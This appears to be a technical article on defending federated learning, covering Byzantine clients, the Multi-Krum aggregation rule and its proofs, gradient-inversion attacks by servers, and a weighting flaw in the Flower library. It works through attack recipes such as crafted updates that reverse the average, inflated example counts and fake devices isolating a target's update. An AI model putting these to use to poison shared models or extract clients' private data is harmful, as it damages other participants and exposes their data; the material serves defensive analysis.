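# Multi-Krum and secure aggregation in federated learning

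## Federated learning and the two threats to it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the many parties that hold it. These parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. A central server sends each client the current model, each client uses its own data to compute a change to the model, and the server combines these changes into one. Researchers at Google introduced the method in 2016, and the company has used it for next-word prediction and emoji suggestion on Android phones. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also mentions Apple's models for Siri, hospitals that train jointly on medical records, and banks that train jointly to detect fraud.

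A client can spoil the model for everyone by sending a false proposal, and the server can work out a client's data from an honest one. Multi-Krum, a rule for combining the clients' proposals, protects the model by averaging only those that lie close to their nearest neighbours. Secure aggregation is a family of cryptographic protocols that let the server learn the sum of the proposals but no individual one, which protects the clients.

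### One training round

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) separates cross-device projects, where the clients are phones or other small devices, from cross-silo projects, where they are organisations. A cross-silo project typically has between 2 and 100 clients, nearly always online. A cross-device project draws on a million devices or more, picks 50 to 5,000 of them for each round, and runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds. Daly and colleagues report that one Japanese model for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, took 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each over 38 days.

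At the start of round t the server broadcasts the model's parameters, a list xₜ of d numbers. Each of the n clients in the round computes an update V, a vector that also has d entries, one for every parameter. The server feeds the n updates to a function F, the aggregation rule, and applies the single vector that comes out:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

Here γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The usual choice of F is the average.

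The contents of V depend on the algorithm. In federated stochastic gradient descent (FedSGD), the update is a gradient. It points in the direction in which the model's error on a batch of the client's data rises fastest, so the formula subtracts it. In federated averaging (FedAvg), the client takes several local training steps before it replies. The server then averages the resulting models, which amounts to adding the mean change in parameters to xₜ. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), a survey of industrial systems, lists FedAvg and its variants among the most popular algorithms in use.

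Honest updates differ from one another for two reasons. First, each client computes its update on a random sample, which adds noise. Using four times as much data per update halves this noise. Second, clients hold different kinds of data; for example, one phone's owner writes about football and another's about tax law. Their updates therefore point in different directions however many examples each one uses. This difference in data, called heterogeneity, makes an honest client with unusual data hard to tell from a dishonest one.

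Google has recently moved away from this kind of round. In the system Daly and colleagues describe, phones upload encrypted training data once, and the training runs on servers inside trusted execution environments. This hardware keeps its memory secret from the server's operator and can prove which program it is running. The system has so far trained models of up to 10 million parameters. Both threats remain in systems where clients still compute updates and send them to a server.

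### Malicious clients

In distributed computing, a Byzantine fault is arbitrary behaviour by a component of a system. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022) treats it as the most general type of fault, in a list that also includes crashes, missing replies and replies at the wrong time. A Byzantine fault need not involve malice. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists software bugs, network asynchrony, biases in local datasets and attackers among the causes. This conference paper presented Krum, the simplest case of Multi-Krum. Its inclusion of biased local data is awkward because an honest hospital with unusual patients would fit that description.

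*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the preprint of the same work, sets out the formal model. It assumes that up to f of the n clients (called workers in the paper) are Byzantine. A Byzantine client can send any vector, and if it sends nothing, the server uses a vector of zeros. Byzantine clients know the aggregation rule and every other client's update. They can also coordinate, so one may send an update only to make another's look ordinary. The server knows the maximum number of Byzantine clients but not which clients they are.

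Few real attackers would know this much. The preprint deliberately assumes full knowledge because a guarantee that holds against such an attacker also holds against every weaker one. Its assumptions about honest participants and the server are much less cautious. It assumes that all honest updates are independent draws from one distribution whose mean is the true gradient, which rules out heterogeneity, and that the server is reliable.

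Averaging fails completely under this model. Suppose the server computes a weighted sum λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ with fixed weights, none of them zero, and suppose client n is Byzantine and wants the result to be some vector U. It sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

and the sum equals U. That is the whole proof of the preprint's first lemma. It covers the plain average, where every weight is 1/n, and equally an average that gives fixed extra weight to clients with more data.

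Suppose five clients train a model with two parameters. Four honest clients send (1, 2), (1.2, 1.8), (0.8, 2.2) and (1, 2), which add up to (4, 8) and average (1, 2). An attacker controls the fifth client and wants the average of all five updates to be U = (−1, −2), the exact opposite of the honest average. The fifth client therefore sends 5 · (−1, −2) − (4, 8) = (−9, −18). The five updates sum to (−5, −10), so their average is (−1, −2), and the server applies this to the model.

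Adding honest clients does not help much. To reverse the honest average g among n clients, the attacker sends −(2n − 1) · g, which is nine times the honest length for n = 5 and about 13,000 times for a round of 6,500 phones. No fixed weighted sum limits that length. The attacker also does not need to know the other updates. Without them it loses precision, but a large enough vector still pulls the average in the direction the attacker chooses.

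The update (−9, −18) is easy to spot when the five updates are seen side by side. Blanchard and colleagues note that the server could cancel the attack by setting the attacker's weight to zero, if it could identify the attacker. One crude way to do so is to reject updates above a certain length. The lemma does not cover this rule, since the weights then depend on what the clients sent, but the rule would not stop an attacker who keeps to an ordinary length. Multi-Krum goes further and uses the distances between updates, so in its plain form it needs a server that can see every update separately.

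### A server that reads the updates

A gradient depends on the data that produced it, and in some networks an observer can recover that data by division. If a network's first layer is fully connected, each neuron in that layer takes in the whole input x. The neuron computes w · x + b, with weights w and a bias b, and passes the result on only if it is positive. If c is the derivative of the loss with respect to w · x + b, the gradient is c · x for the weights and c for the bias. The update contains both gradients, so an observer can divide the first by the second to get x exactly, as long as c is not zero.

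With a batch of several inputs, the gradients add up, and the division recovers an input only from a neuron that a single input has activated. Suppose neuron A responds only to the input (0.2, 0.8), with c = 0.5. Its weight gradient is (0.10, 0.40) and its bias gradient is 0.5, so dividing the first by the second gives (0.2, 0.8). Neuron B responds to that input with c = 0.3 and to a second input, (0.6, 0.4), with c = 0.2. Its summed gradients are (0.18, 0.32) and 0.5, and their ratio, (0.36, 0.64), is a blend of the two inputs. But the server has its own copy of the model, so once it has recovered the first input, it can compute that input's contribution to neuron B, (0.06, 0.24) and 0.3, and subtract it. This leaves (0.12, 0.08) and 0.2, and their ratio is the second input.

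*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) turned this subtraction into a full attack. The server tries every possible label for each candidate input and keeps the one that reproduces the observed bias gradients. If no label does, the candidate is a blend and the server discards it. The server then repeats the process on the remainder. Without tampering with anything, the server recovered on average 99.7% of a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs and 94.7% of a batch of 128 from a single update. It recovered only 17.5% of a batch of 256, and only 48.4% of a batch of 64 handwritten digits from MNIST.

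The setting favours the attacker. The network had two layers, with 1,000 neurons in the first, and its weights were random, as they are at the start of training. The client sent a single FedSGD gradient. The method needs a fully connected first layer. FedAvg and networks that begin with a convolution are left to future work.

Other evidence points the opposite way for image models used in practice. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) studied a slower approach, in which the attacker starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it until the update it would cause matches the real one. The paper tested this on five modern ImageNet classifiers in their standard form, with one image per update and the label known. Only Swin-T's gradient yielded recognisable structure, and adding a second image to the batch reduced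 that to noise. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that larger batches, higher resolution and several local training steps weaken this approach.

The danger seems to depend heavily on the network and on how much data goes into each update, which is a problem for anyone who has to certify a system in advance. Valadi and colleagues tested one target image per setting, and they warn that the small convolutional networks common in medical imaging resemble configurations they managed to invert. They also describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The privacy regulator concluded that the model weights each provider shared might expose patient data, and the project was not extended.

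How much a server can learn also depends on whether it deviates from the protocol. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol exactly but analyzes whatever it receives. The attack of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, in the form described above, assumes this kind of server, as do the tests of Valadi and colleagues and *TIGER* (2026), an attack on transformer models for text. Clients cannot detect the analysis because everything the server sends them follows the protocol.

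A malicious server deviates from the protocol, most often by sending clients an altered model. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021), in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, rescaled the first layer's weights so that each neuron would tend to respond to a single input, and extracted more than half of a 100-image ImageNet batch without error. The 2026 attack, using its own modifications to the model, reached 98% of a batch of 300. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, examined four recent attacks that alter the model and found that clients could detect them by checking for improbable weight patterns and odd behaviour of the loss and gradients. A malicious server can also send false information about the protocol itself, for example by giving clients conflicting information about who has dropped out of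 the round.

Either server may also collude with clients. *FastSecAgg* (2020), a secure aggregation protocol, assumes the server may pool everything it sees with up to T of the clients in a round, where T is the collusion threshold, and requires that their joint view reveal nothing about the other clients' updates beyond the sum. T can never reach n − 1, whatever cryptography is used, because, as *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) points out, a server colluding with all clients but one can subtract their updates from the sum to get the last client's update.

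The server often chooses who takes part, which could let it isolate one device's update. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, describe a server that fills a round with its own fake devices and one real target. The fake devices send zeros, so the sum is the target's update. Google researchers placed 189 fake devices in Gboard's training for a study, so inserting them is technically possible, but Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues expect the cost to restrict the attack to well-funded adversaries.

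Work on the two threats started from opposite assumptions about whom to trust. Blanchard and colleagues trusted the server but not the clients. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), which describes an early protocol for hiding updates, assumes that all users follow the rules but that the server may try to learn their updates or may lie. A bank consortium or a fleet of phones can face both threats in the same round.

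Multi-Krum and similar defences against malicious clients must compare individual updates with one another, but secure aggregation hides those updates from the server that would compare them. Using both requires a way to measure distances between updates that the server cannot read.

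## How Multi-Krum scores, selects and averages updates

Suppose the server can read every update. A natural way to use the distances between updates is to pick the one that lies closest to all the others. For each update Vᵢ, the server adds up the squared distances to every other update,

Σⱼ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖²

and applies the update with the smallest total. Here ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. This rule defeats the simple attack on averaging, because a single huge vector gets a huge total and loses. Blanchard and colleagues point out in their preprint that it tolerates one Byzantine client but not two.

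### How two colluders defeat the naive rule

Let V̄ be the barycentre of the updates, which is their plain average. For any candidate U,

Σⱼ ‖U − Vⱼ‖² = Σⱼ ‖V̄ − Vⱼ‖² + n · ‖U − V̄‖²

The first term on the right is the same for every candidate, so the rule picks the update nearest the plain average, which attackers can move wherever they like.

A lone attacker gains nothing by moving the barycentre, the average of all n updates. If the attacker's update is a distance D from the average of the honest updates, the barycentre is D/n from the honest average and (n − 1)D/n from the attacker's update. When D is large, an honest update is closer to the barycentre than the attacker's, so a rule that selects the closest update picks an honest one.

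Two attackers working together can control which update the rule returns. Suppose five honest clients send the one-dimensional updates 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which add up to 5. One attacker sends 115 and the other sends 20. The barycentre is (5 + 115 + 20)/7 = 20, which equals the second attacker's update, so the rule returns 20. The squared distances from 20 to the other updates total about 10,830, compared with about 13,304 for the best honest update, 1.2. To make the rule return any other number U, the attackers send U and 6U − 5.

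The attack works because the update at 115 adds a very large amount to every honest client's total. One remedy is to examine every group of n − f updates and keep the most compact one. Blanchard and colleagues rejected this because the computation it requires grows exponentially. With 7 clients and f = 2 there are 21 groups, but with 100 clients and f = 20 there are about 5 × 10²⁰.

### The Krum score

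Krum keeps the sum of squared distances but counts only the nearest neighbours. Let N(i) be the n − f − 2 other updates closest to Vᵢ. The Krum score is

s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖², summed over the j in N(i)

and Krum returns the update with the lowest score.

Counting only the n − f − 2 nearest updates limits how much attackers can raise an honest client's score. There are n − 1 other updates, so the score leaves out the f + 1 farthest. At most f of those are Byzantine, so at least one is honest. Any Byzantine update that counts towards the score is therefore no farther away than that honest update.

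This number of neighbours also makes it hard for a Byzantine update far from the honest ones to get a low score. At most f − 1 other updates are Byzantine, so at least n − 2f − 1 of its neighbours are honest, and its distance from them raises its score. In the attack above, f = 2 and each update has three neighbours. The neighbours of the update 20 are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which give it a score of about 1,072, while the update 1.0 has a score of 0.06. The update 115 no longer affects any score except its own.

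Krum's guarantee requires n > 2f + 2, so a round of 100 clients can tolerate at most 48 attackers. Seven clients are too few for f = 3, because each score then counts only two neighbours. If all three attackers send 10, each has two identical neighbours and a score of zero, so Krum returns 10. The same attack works whenever n = 2f + 1, since each score then counts f − 1 neighbours and each attacker has f − 1 accomplices.

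The case n = 2f + 2 is less clear. An attacker whose update is far from the honest ones still needs one honest neighbour, and Blanchard and colleagues left open whether their condition could be relaxed. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) count n − f − 1 neighbours, one more than Blanchard and colleagues, and need only n > 2f for their own robustness result.

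### Multi-Krum step by step

Multi-Krum, in the form now in general use, takes the n updates and the two settings f and m, and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the squared distance Dᵢⱼ = ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖² for every pair of updates.
2. For each update Vᵢ, find the n − f − 2 other updates with the smallest Dᵢⱼ. These form N(i).
3. Add up those distances to get the score s(i).
4. Let S be the set of the m updates with the lowest scores. If scores are tied, prefer the client with the smaller identifier.
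5. Return the average of the selected updates, F = (1/m) · Σ Vᵢ, summed over the i in S.

If both attackers now send 10, the seven updates are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 10 and 10. With f = 2, each score again counts three neighbours.

| Update | Squared distances to its three neighbours | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.06 |
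| 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0 + 77.44 + 79.21 | 156.65 |
| 10 | 0 + 77.44 + 79.21 | 156.65 |

With m = 3, Multi-Krum selects 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and returns 1.0, which is also the average of the honest updates. The plain mean of all seven updates is 3.57. With m = 1, the same three updates tie for the lowest score, and Krum returns 0.9 if the clients are numbered in the order of the table. The definition by Bareilles and colleagues counts one more neighbour, which breaks the tie in favour of 1.0.

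Steps 1 to 4 depend only on the distances. In step 5, the server needs only the sum of the selected updates. Adding the same vector to every update leaves the distances unchanged, so the selection is the same whether the clients all return their new model parameters or all return the change from the old ones.

### Two procedures with the same name

The March 2017 preprint describes a different procedure, called m-Krum. The server runs Krum, sets aside the selected update, and repeats this on the remaining updates until it has m updates to average. Each removal leaves one fewer update, so the next round scores each update against one fewer neighbour.

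The preprint requires n − m > 2f + 2 for this procedure, which means at least ten clients when f = 2 and m = 3. The seven-client example shows what can go wrong with fewer. Krum first selects 0.9. Each of the remaining six updates is then scored on its two nearest neighbours, and 1.1 is selected with a score of 0.02. For the five updates left (0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 10 and 10), each score counts only one neighbour, so each 10 scores zero while the honest updates score 0.04. The third update selected is therefore 10, and the average of the three is 4.0, which is worse than the plain mean.

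In the preprint, Blanchard and colleagues mention the alternative of scoring the updates once and taking the m best, but leave its resilience as an open question. The name Multi-Krum soon came to mean this alternative. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2020) define Multi-Krum this way in *Byzantine Tolerant Gradient Descent For Distributed Machine Learning With Adversaries*, a patent application they first filed in November 2017, and so do Bareilles and colleagues. Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2019) also use this version in *AGGREGATHOR*, a system that adds Byzantine-resilient training to Google's TensorFlow software.

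The difference matters most when m is large. With 20 clients and f = 6, the iterated procedure limits m to 5, while the score-once version can average 14 updates. Proofs for the iterated procedure don't directly apply to the score-once version, whose proofs came later. From here on, "Multi-Krum" means the score-once version.

### Choosing m

Krum discards all but one update, so each step of the model relies on a single client's data. An average of m independent honest updates has 1/m of the variance of a single update. With m = 14, the typical error due to sampling noise falls by a factor of about 3.7. The selected updates are not strictly independent, since the server chose them for lying close together, but averaging them still reduces noise. Damaskinos and colleagues also note that m = 1 slows convergence and recommend the highest m that is safe.

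The upper limit for m is n − f, because if f clients really are Byzantine, any larger selection must include at least one of them. In the seven-client example, m = 5 still gives 1.0, m = 6 gives 2.5, and m = 7 gives the plain mean of 3.57. Damaskinos and colleagues use a slightly lower limit, n − f − 2, because their proof doesn't cover larger values. Even within the limit, Multi-Krum can select a Byzantine update, since one that lies near the honest updates can also score well.

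The patent application describes the choice of m as a trade-off between convergence speed and resilience. That is clearly true when m is above n − f, but below that, theory suggests that a larger m can improve resilience. Bareilles and colleagues derive an upper limit on Multi-Krum's worst-case error that stays flat while m is small and then falls, reaching its lowest value at m = n − f. When f is a tiny fraction of n, the fall begins at about m = 0.17n. A falling upper limit does not prove that the error falls, but in the experiments Bareilles and colleagues cite, Multi-Krum was also more robust and faster than Krum. Many practitioners have reached the same conclusion, and some papers test only Multi-Krum.

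Even at m = n − f, the server discards f updates in every round, including rounds in which every client is honest. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (2019) puts the learning speed of multi-Bulyan, a related rule, at (n − f)/n that of averaging, which is 70% with 20 clients and f = 6. Setting f high as a precaution therefore slows learning in every round.

### What the scoring costs

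Computing the distances between all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of updates takes on the order of n²d operations, because each distance takes about d. Sorting the n distances for each of the n updates adds n² log n, so the preprint gives the total as order n²(d + log n). The patent application replaces the sorting with Quickselect, which finds the smallest entries of a list without fully sorting it, and reduces the expected total to order n²d. The saving is negligible for neural networks, because d is in the millions or more and log n is below 20 for any realistic round.

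The factor n² makes Multi-Krum much slower than averaging when there are many clients. With 100 clients and 10 million parameters, it computes 4,950 distances, which takes about 50 times as many operations as adding up the updates. For a round of 6,500 phones, the ratio is about 3,250. Multi-Krum also needs more memory. A server that averages can add each update to a running total and delete it, but Multi-Krum must keep all the updates until it has finished scoring. With 100 clients, that is a billion numbers, or 4 gigabytes at 32 bits each.

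In a cluster with few clients, scoring takes much less time than computing the gradients. Damaskinos and colleagues split the scoring into parallel tasks and measured an overhead of 19% over ordinary TensorFlow when no one attacked. The iterated procedure takes m times as much computation if the server starts over after each removal, as the preprint assumes. But the server can reuse the distances it has already computed, because removing one update doesn't change the distances between the others. In their version of Bulyan, a stricter rule that applies Multi-Krum repeatedly, Damaskinos and colleagues compute the distances once and then update only the scores.

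### The 2017 experiments

The patent application also describes the experiments from the 2017 paper. They used two small datasets: spambase, which has 4,601 emails labelled as spam or not, and MNIST, whose training set has 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The models were a multilayer perceptron (a plain neural network) with two hidden layers and a four-layer convolutional network.

In the basic test, 20 clients trained the perceptron on spambase, and each honest client computed its gradient from a batch of three emails. A third of the clients were Byzantine and sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 200 in every coordinate. With averaging, training did not converge. With Krum, the perceptron learned about as well as it did when there were no attackers. But when there were no attackers, it learned more slowly with Krum than with averaging.

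The small batches explain much of this slowdown. Each client computes its update from three emails, so averaging over 20 clients uses 60 emails per round, Krum uses three, and Multi-Krum with m = n − f uses about 40. In the corresponding test on spambase, Multi-Krum with a third of the clients Byzantine did as well as averaging did with no Byzantine clients. When Blanchard and colleagues compared several rules without attackers, Multi-Krum was about as fast as averaging, and Krum was among the slowest.

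In a more deliberate attack, each Byzantine client computed an accurate gradient from the whole dataset, reversed it and greatly scaled it up. With 45% of the clients attacking, Krum's error after 500 rounds matched that of averaging without attackers once each honest client's batch size reached 20 examples. This held for the perceptron on both datasets, and Multi-Krum gave similar results with the convolutional network on MNIST. If these tests also used 20 clients, nine were attackers and 2f + 2 equals n, so the good results came from a case just outside the condition for Krum's guarantee.

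The three conference reviewers of the paper by Blanchard and colleagues disagreed about how much these results showed. One objected that Krum lagged far behind averaging without attackers and proved useful only at an attack rate that seemed implausibly high. This reviewer kept a negative vote to the end, on the ground that few practitioners would accept a less accurate model as the price of protection. Another reviewer found the paper clear and thorough but criticised the experiments:

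- The datasets were small enough for a single machine, so distributed training was unnecessary.
- The paper gave no reason for a batch size of three.
- Round 500 comes early in training. Even with batches of 100, a client has processed only 50,000 examples by then, less than one pass through MNIST.
- Setting m = n − f assumes that the server knows the number of attackers, and the paper tested no other m for comparison.

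The objection about speed applies much more to Krum than to Multi-Krum, which lost little speed in the same experiments. The attacks were also easy to detect. Random vectors with a standard deviation of 200 per coordinate and hugely enlarged gradients both lie far from any update an honest client would send, and a simple limit on update length would probably have stopped them too. The experiments therefore confirm that Multi-Krum removes distant updates, but they do not test it against attackers whose updates stay close to those of honest clients.

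### Multi-Krum in the Flower library

Flower, an open-source library for federated learning, includes Multi-Krum. Its *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum* (2025) scores each client's reply once, using n − f − 2 neighbours, and selects the m replies with the lowest scores. The user sets f through `num_malicious_nodes` (default 0) and m through `num_nodes_to_select` (default 1). With these defaults, the strategy is Krum, and each score ignores only the farthest update.

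The code does not check that n exceeds 2f + 2 or that m is at most n − f. With seven clients, f = 3 and three attackers who all send 10, it returns 10 without a warning. Clients that drop out can cause the same failure, because the code counts only valid replies towards n. For example, a round of 20 clients with f = 8 satisfies n > 2f + 2, but if three honest clients fail to reply, n falls to 17 and each score uses seven neighbours. Eight attackers who send identical updates then all score zero. In the 2017 model, the server would have replaced each missing update with zeros and kept n at 20.

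Numerical precision is a smaller worry. The code compares the full model parameters that clients return and computes each squared distance as ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x · y. This is fast, but it subtracts large numbers that are nearly equal. For a model with a squared length of 10,000, 32-bit arithmetic introduces an error of roughly 0.001 into each squared distance. Late in training, when clients return almost identical models, these errors could change the ranking. Subtracting the old model from every reply before computing the distances would make the errors much smaller.

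Flower's final average departs from the published rule in a way that matters more for security. Multi-Krum gives each selected update the weight 1/m, but Flower weights the selected updates by `num-examples`, which is meant to be the amount of data a client trained on. Its Multi-Krum class inherits this weighting from the library's federated averaging class. Flower's *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.fedavg* (2025) takes the number from the metrics in each client's own reply. Neither class checks it against anything the server knows independently, and the Krum score ignores it.

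A client can therefore increase its own weight by reporting more examples, provided that Multi-Krum selects its update. Suppose the server selects the updates 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and each client reports 100 examples. The weighted average is 1.0. If the client that sent 1.1 reports 10,000 examples instead, the average rises to about 1.097. If the server selects 14 clients, and 13 report 100 examples each while the other reports a million, that client receives 99.9% of the total weight.

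If all the weights are positive, the result is still a weighted average of the selected updates, so the false number cannot bring back a remote update such as 10. But an attacker whose update is close enough to the honest ones to be selected can use the false number to replace the average with its own update. This gives the attacker far more influence than the 1/m share in the published rule and cancels the noise reduction that a large m provides.

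Changing `weighted_by_key`, the setting that selects the metric used as the weight, does not solve the problem. As Flower's *how to aggregate evaluation results* explains, the metrics arrive in the messages that clients send back, so a malicious client can falsify any of them. To apply the published rule, the server has to overwrite the reported numbers with equal weights before it averages. If clients with more data should count for more, the server can use dataset sizes verified in advance, or at least cap the numbers that clients report.

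## What has been proved about Multi-Krum

The 2017 experiments covered two attacks, both with updates far from the honest ones. A proof has to cover every vector that a Byzantine client could send, and Krum has had one since 2017. The literature contains several contradictory claims to the first such proof for Multi-Krum.

### Krum's 2017 guarantee

Blanchard and colleagues began by defining what a rule must achieve. Let g be the true gradient, which in the preprint's model is the mean of the independent honest updates. For an angle α below 90°, a rule F is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if it meets two conditions:

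1. Its expected output E[F] satisfies ⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0, where ⟨·, ·⟩ is the inner product. On average, then, the output points to the same side as g, and a small enough training step reduces the model's error.
2. For r = 2, 3 and 4, the average of ‖F‖ʳ stays below a fixed combination of the corresponding averages for honest updates. This rules out rare but enormous outputs.

To show that Krum meets the first condition, they bounded the distance between E[F] and g by η · √d · σ. Here σ is the noise in each coordinate, so √d · σ is the typical distance between one honest update and g. The factor η depends only on n and f:

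η² = 2 · (n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2))

If η · √d · σ is less than ‖g‖, the expected output is too close to g to point the other way, and the condition holds with sin α = η · √d · σ / ‖g‖. The hard case is when Krum selects a Byzantine update. The proof then relies on that update's score being no higher than any honest update's, because Krum selects the update with the lowest score.

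For n = 100 and f = 10, η is about 20.8, so the gradient g must be more than 20.8 times as long as the typical error of one client's update. This error falls with the square root of the batch size. If a single example's gradient differs from g by the length of g, each client needs at least 431 examples per update. If it differs by ten times that length, each client needs about 43,000. With f = 48, the most that Krum's condition allows for 100 clients, η rises to 346, and even the first case requires about 120,000 examples per client.

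Much of this requirement comes from the proof. With no malicious clients (f = 0), η is still 14.1, because the proof adds up a bound for every client that Krum might select, even though Krum selects only one.

### Why the guarantee stops short of a minimum

As training approaches a minimum, the gradient shrinks towards zero but the sampling noise does not. With a fixed batch size, η · √d · σ eventually exceeds ‖g‖, and the guarantee no longer holds.

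Blanchard and colleagues prove that the gradient converges to zero if the condition on the gradient holds at every point. This assumption forces the noise to vanish wherever the gradient does. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, list this "vanishing variance" among the assumptions that often fail in practice.

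Blanchard and colleagues interpret their theorem more modestly, as showing that training reaches a basin where ‖g‖ is at most η · √d · σ. They call the cost landscape there "almost flat". Inside the basin, attackers can use the noise as cover to bias Krum's choice. But when η is 20.8, the basin includes points where the gradient is 20 times as long as the typical error of an update. Honest clients using a plain average would still easily make progress there.

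### Competing claims to the first proof for Multi-Krum

The 2017 preprint sketches a proof only for the iterated procedure. The sketch applies Krum's guarantee m times, each time to a set with one fewer update, and averages the results. The guarantee requires the honest updates to be independent draws, but the remaining ones are no longer independent once Krum has removed an update for lying close to others. The sketch does not address this. The version that scores updates only once remained an open problem.

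Two years later, Damaskinos and colleagues published *Supplementary proofs* with their paper on AggregaThor and wrote that it "closes this open problem". They argue that every selected update lies, on average, in a cone around the true gradient. A cone is convex, so the average of the selected updates lies in it too. The result is meant to hold for any m up to n − f − 2.

In February 2026, however, Bareilles and colleagues wrote that for Multi-Krum "no theoretical guarantees were available until now". El Mahdi El Mhamdi co-wrote this paper, the 2017 preprint and the AggregaThor paper. The 2026 paper cites AggregaThor as a sign that practitioners prefer Multi-Krum, but it does not discuss the proof in the supplement.

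That proof has a gap. It supposes that the highest-scoring of the m selected updates is a Byzantine update k. The next step, worded as in the 2017 proof, is that k minimises the score and so scores no higher than any honest update. This is true for Krum, which selects only the lowest-scoring update. In Multi-Krum, k has the mth lowest score, and honest updates may well have lower ones.

The seven-client example shows this. The honest updates are again 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, with f = 2 and m = 3, but now both attackers send 1.25. The honest update 1.2 scores 0.015, each 1.25 scores 0.025, and the next best is 1.1 with 0.0425. Multi-Krum selects 1.2 and both copies of 1.25, so the worst-scoring selected update is Byzantine.

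The inequality does hold for the honest updates that Multi-Krum leaves out, and it always leaves some out. But these updates tend to be outliers, so the proof is wrong to assign them the expected distances of a typical random draw. The proof also treats the output, which is an average of m updates, as if it were the worst-scoring selected update. And it uses m for both the number of selected updates and the number of neighbours, which are equal only when m = n − f − 2.

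Even without these errors, the result would cover little of federated learning, because its assumptions, like those of the 2017 proof, rule out heterogeneity.

Farhadkhani and colleagues had closed the gap in 2022, in an appendix. They compare a selected Byzantine update with an honest update that the rule left out, and they bound the latter's score by the honest diameter D, the largest distance between any two honest updates. This bound holds for every honest update, so it doesn't matter which one the rule left out. Nor does the proof need any assumption about how the honest updates arise. For f < n/2 and m ≤ n − f, the distance between Multi-Krum's output and the honest average is at most λ · D, with

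λ = (1 + √((n − f)/(n − 2f))) · min(1, (n − m)/(n − f))

For n = 100 and f = 10, λ is 2.06 for Krum and 0.23 for Multi-Krum with m = 90. Farhadkhani and colleagues call their version Multi-Krum* because it counts n − f − 1 neighbours, one more than the original. Bareilles and colleagues count the same number, so both papers study the same rule. So the claim that no guarantee existed before 2026 is wrong, although the 2019 proof does not refute it.

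The 2026 paper improves how the guarantee measures disagreement among honest clients by using the variance instead of the diameter. A single honest client with unusual data can make the diameter very large, but it affects the variance much less because the variance averages over all the honest clients.

### The robustness coefficient

In the example with two attackers at 1.25, Multi-Krum returns 1.233, while the honest average is 1.0. The squared error is 0.0544, and the variance of the honest updates is 0.02, so the error is 2.72 times the variance. The robustness coefficient κ* is the highest value this ratio can reach, whatever the clients send:

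κ* = sup ‖F(V₁, …, Vₙ) − V̄(H)‖² / Var(H)

Here H is a group of n − f updates, V̄(H) is their average, and Var(H) is their mean squared distance from that average. The supremum runs over all possible updates and all such groups, because the server does not know which group is honest. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) introduced the criterion that a rule is (f, κ)-robust if the ratio never exceeds κ. Bareilles and colleagues define a rule's κ* as the smallest such κ.

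No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f). Suppose 90 clients send 0 and ten send 1. If the ten are the attackers, the honest updates are identical, so any rule with a finite coefficient must return 0. But the attackers could instead be ten of the clients that sent 0. The server receives the same 100 numbers, so the rule still returns 0, but the honest average is now 10/90 and the honest variance is about 0.099. The squared error is then 0.125 times that variance, which matches f/(n − 2f) for n = 100 and f = 10.

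### How the 2026 proof works

Bareilles and colleagues define the score s(V) as the average squared distance from V to the n − f nearest updates, counting V itself. This ranks updates exactly as a sum over n − f − 1 neighbours would. Their proof has three steps:

1. **The selected scores are low.** An honest update's score is at most its average squared distance to the honest updates, since the score uses the nearest n − f updates and the honest ones are merely some group of n − f. Averaged over all pairs of honest updates, the squared distance is exactly 2 · Var(H). The m lowest scores average no more than the honest scores do, so the selected updates score at most 2 · Var(H) on average.
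2. **Every neighbourhood is mostly honest.** A neighbourhood has n − f members and at most f of them are Byzantine, so at least n − 2f are honest. With 100 clients and f = 10, that is 80 out of 90, even around a Byzantine update.
3. **A low score therefore means a small error.** A selected update lies close to its 80 or more honest neighbours, by step 1, and these cannot all lie far from the honest average, because that would raise the honest variance. Adding the two distances bounds the update's own distance from the honest average.

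With the best choice of weights in step 3, the result is

κ* ≤ (√2 + 1)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f)

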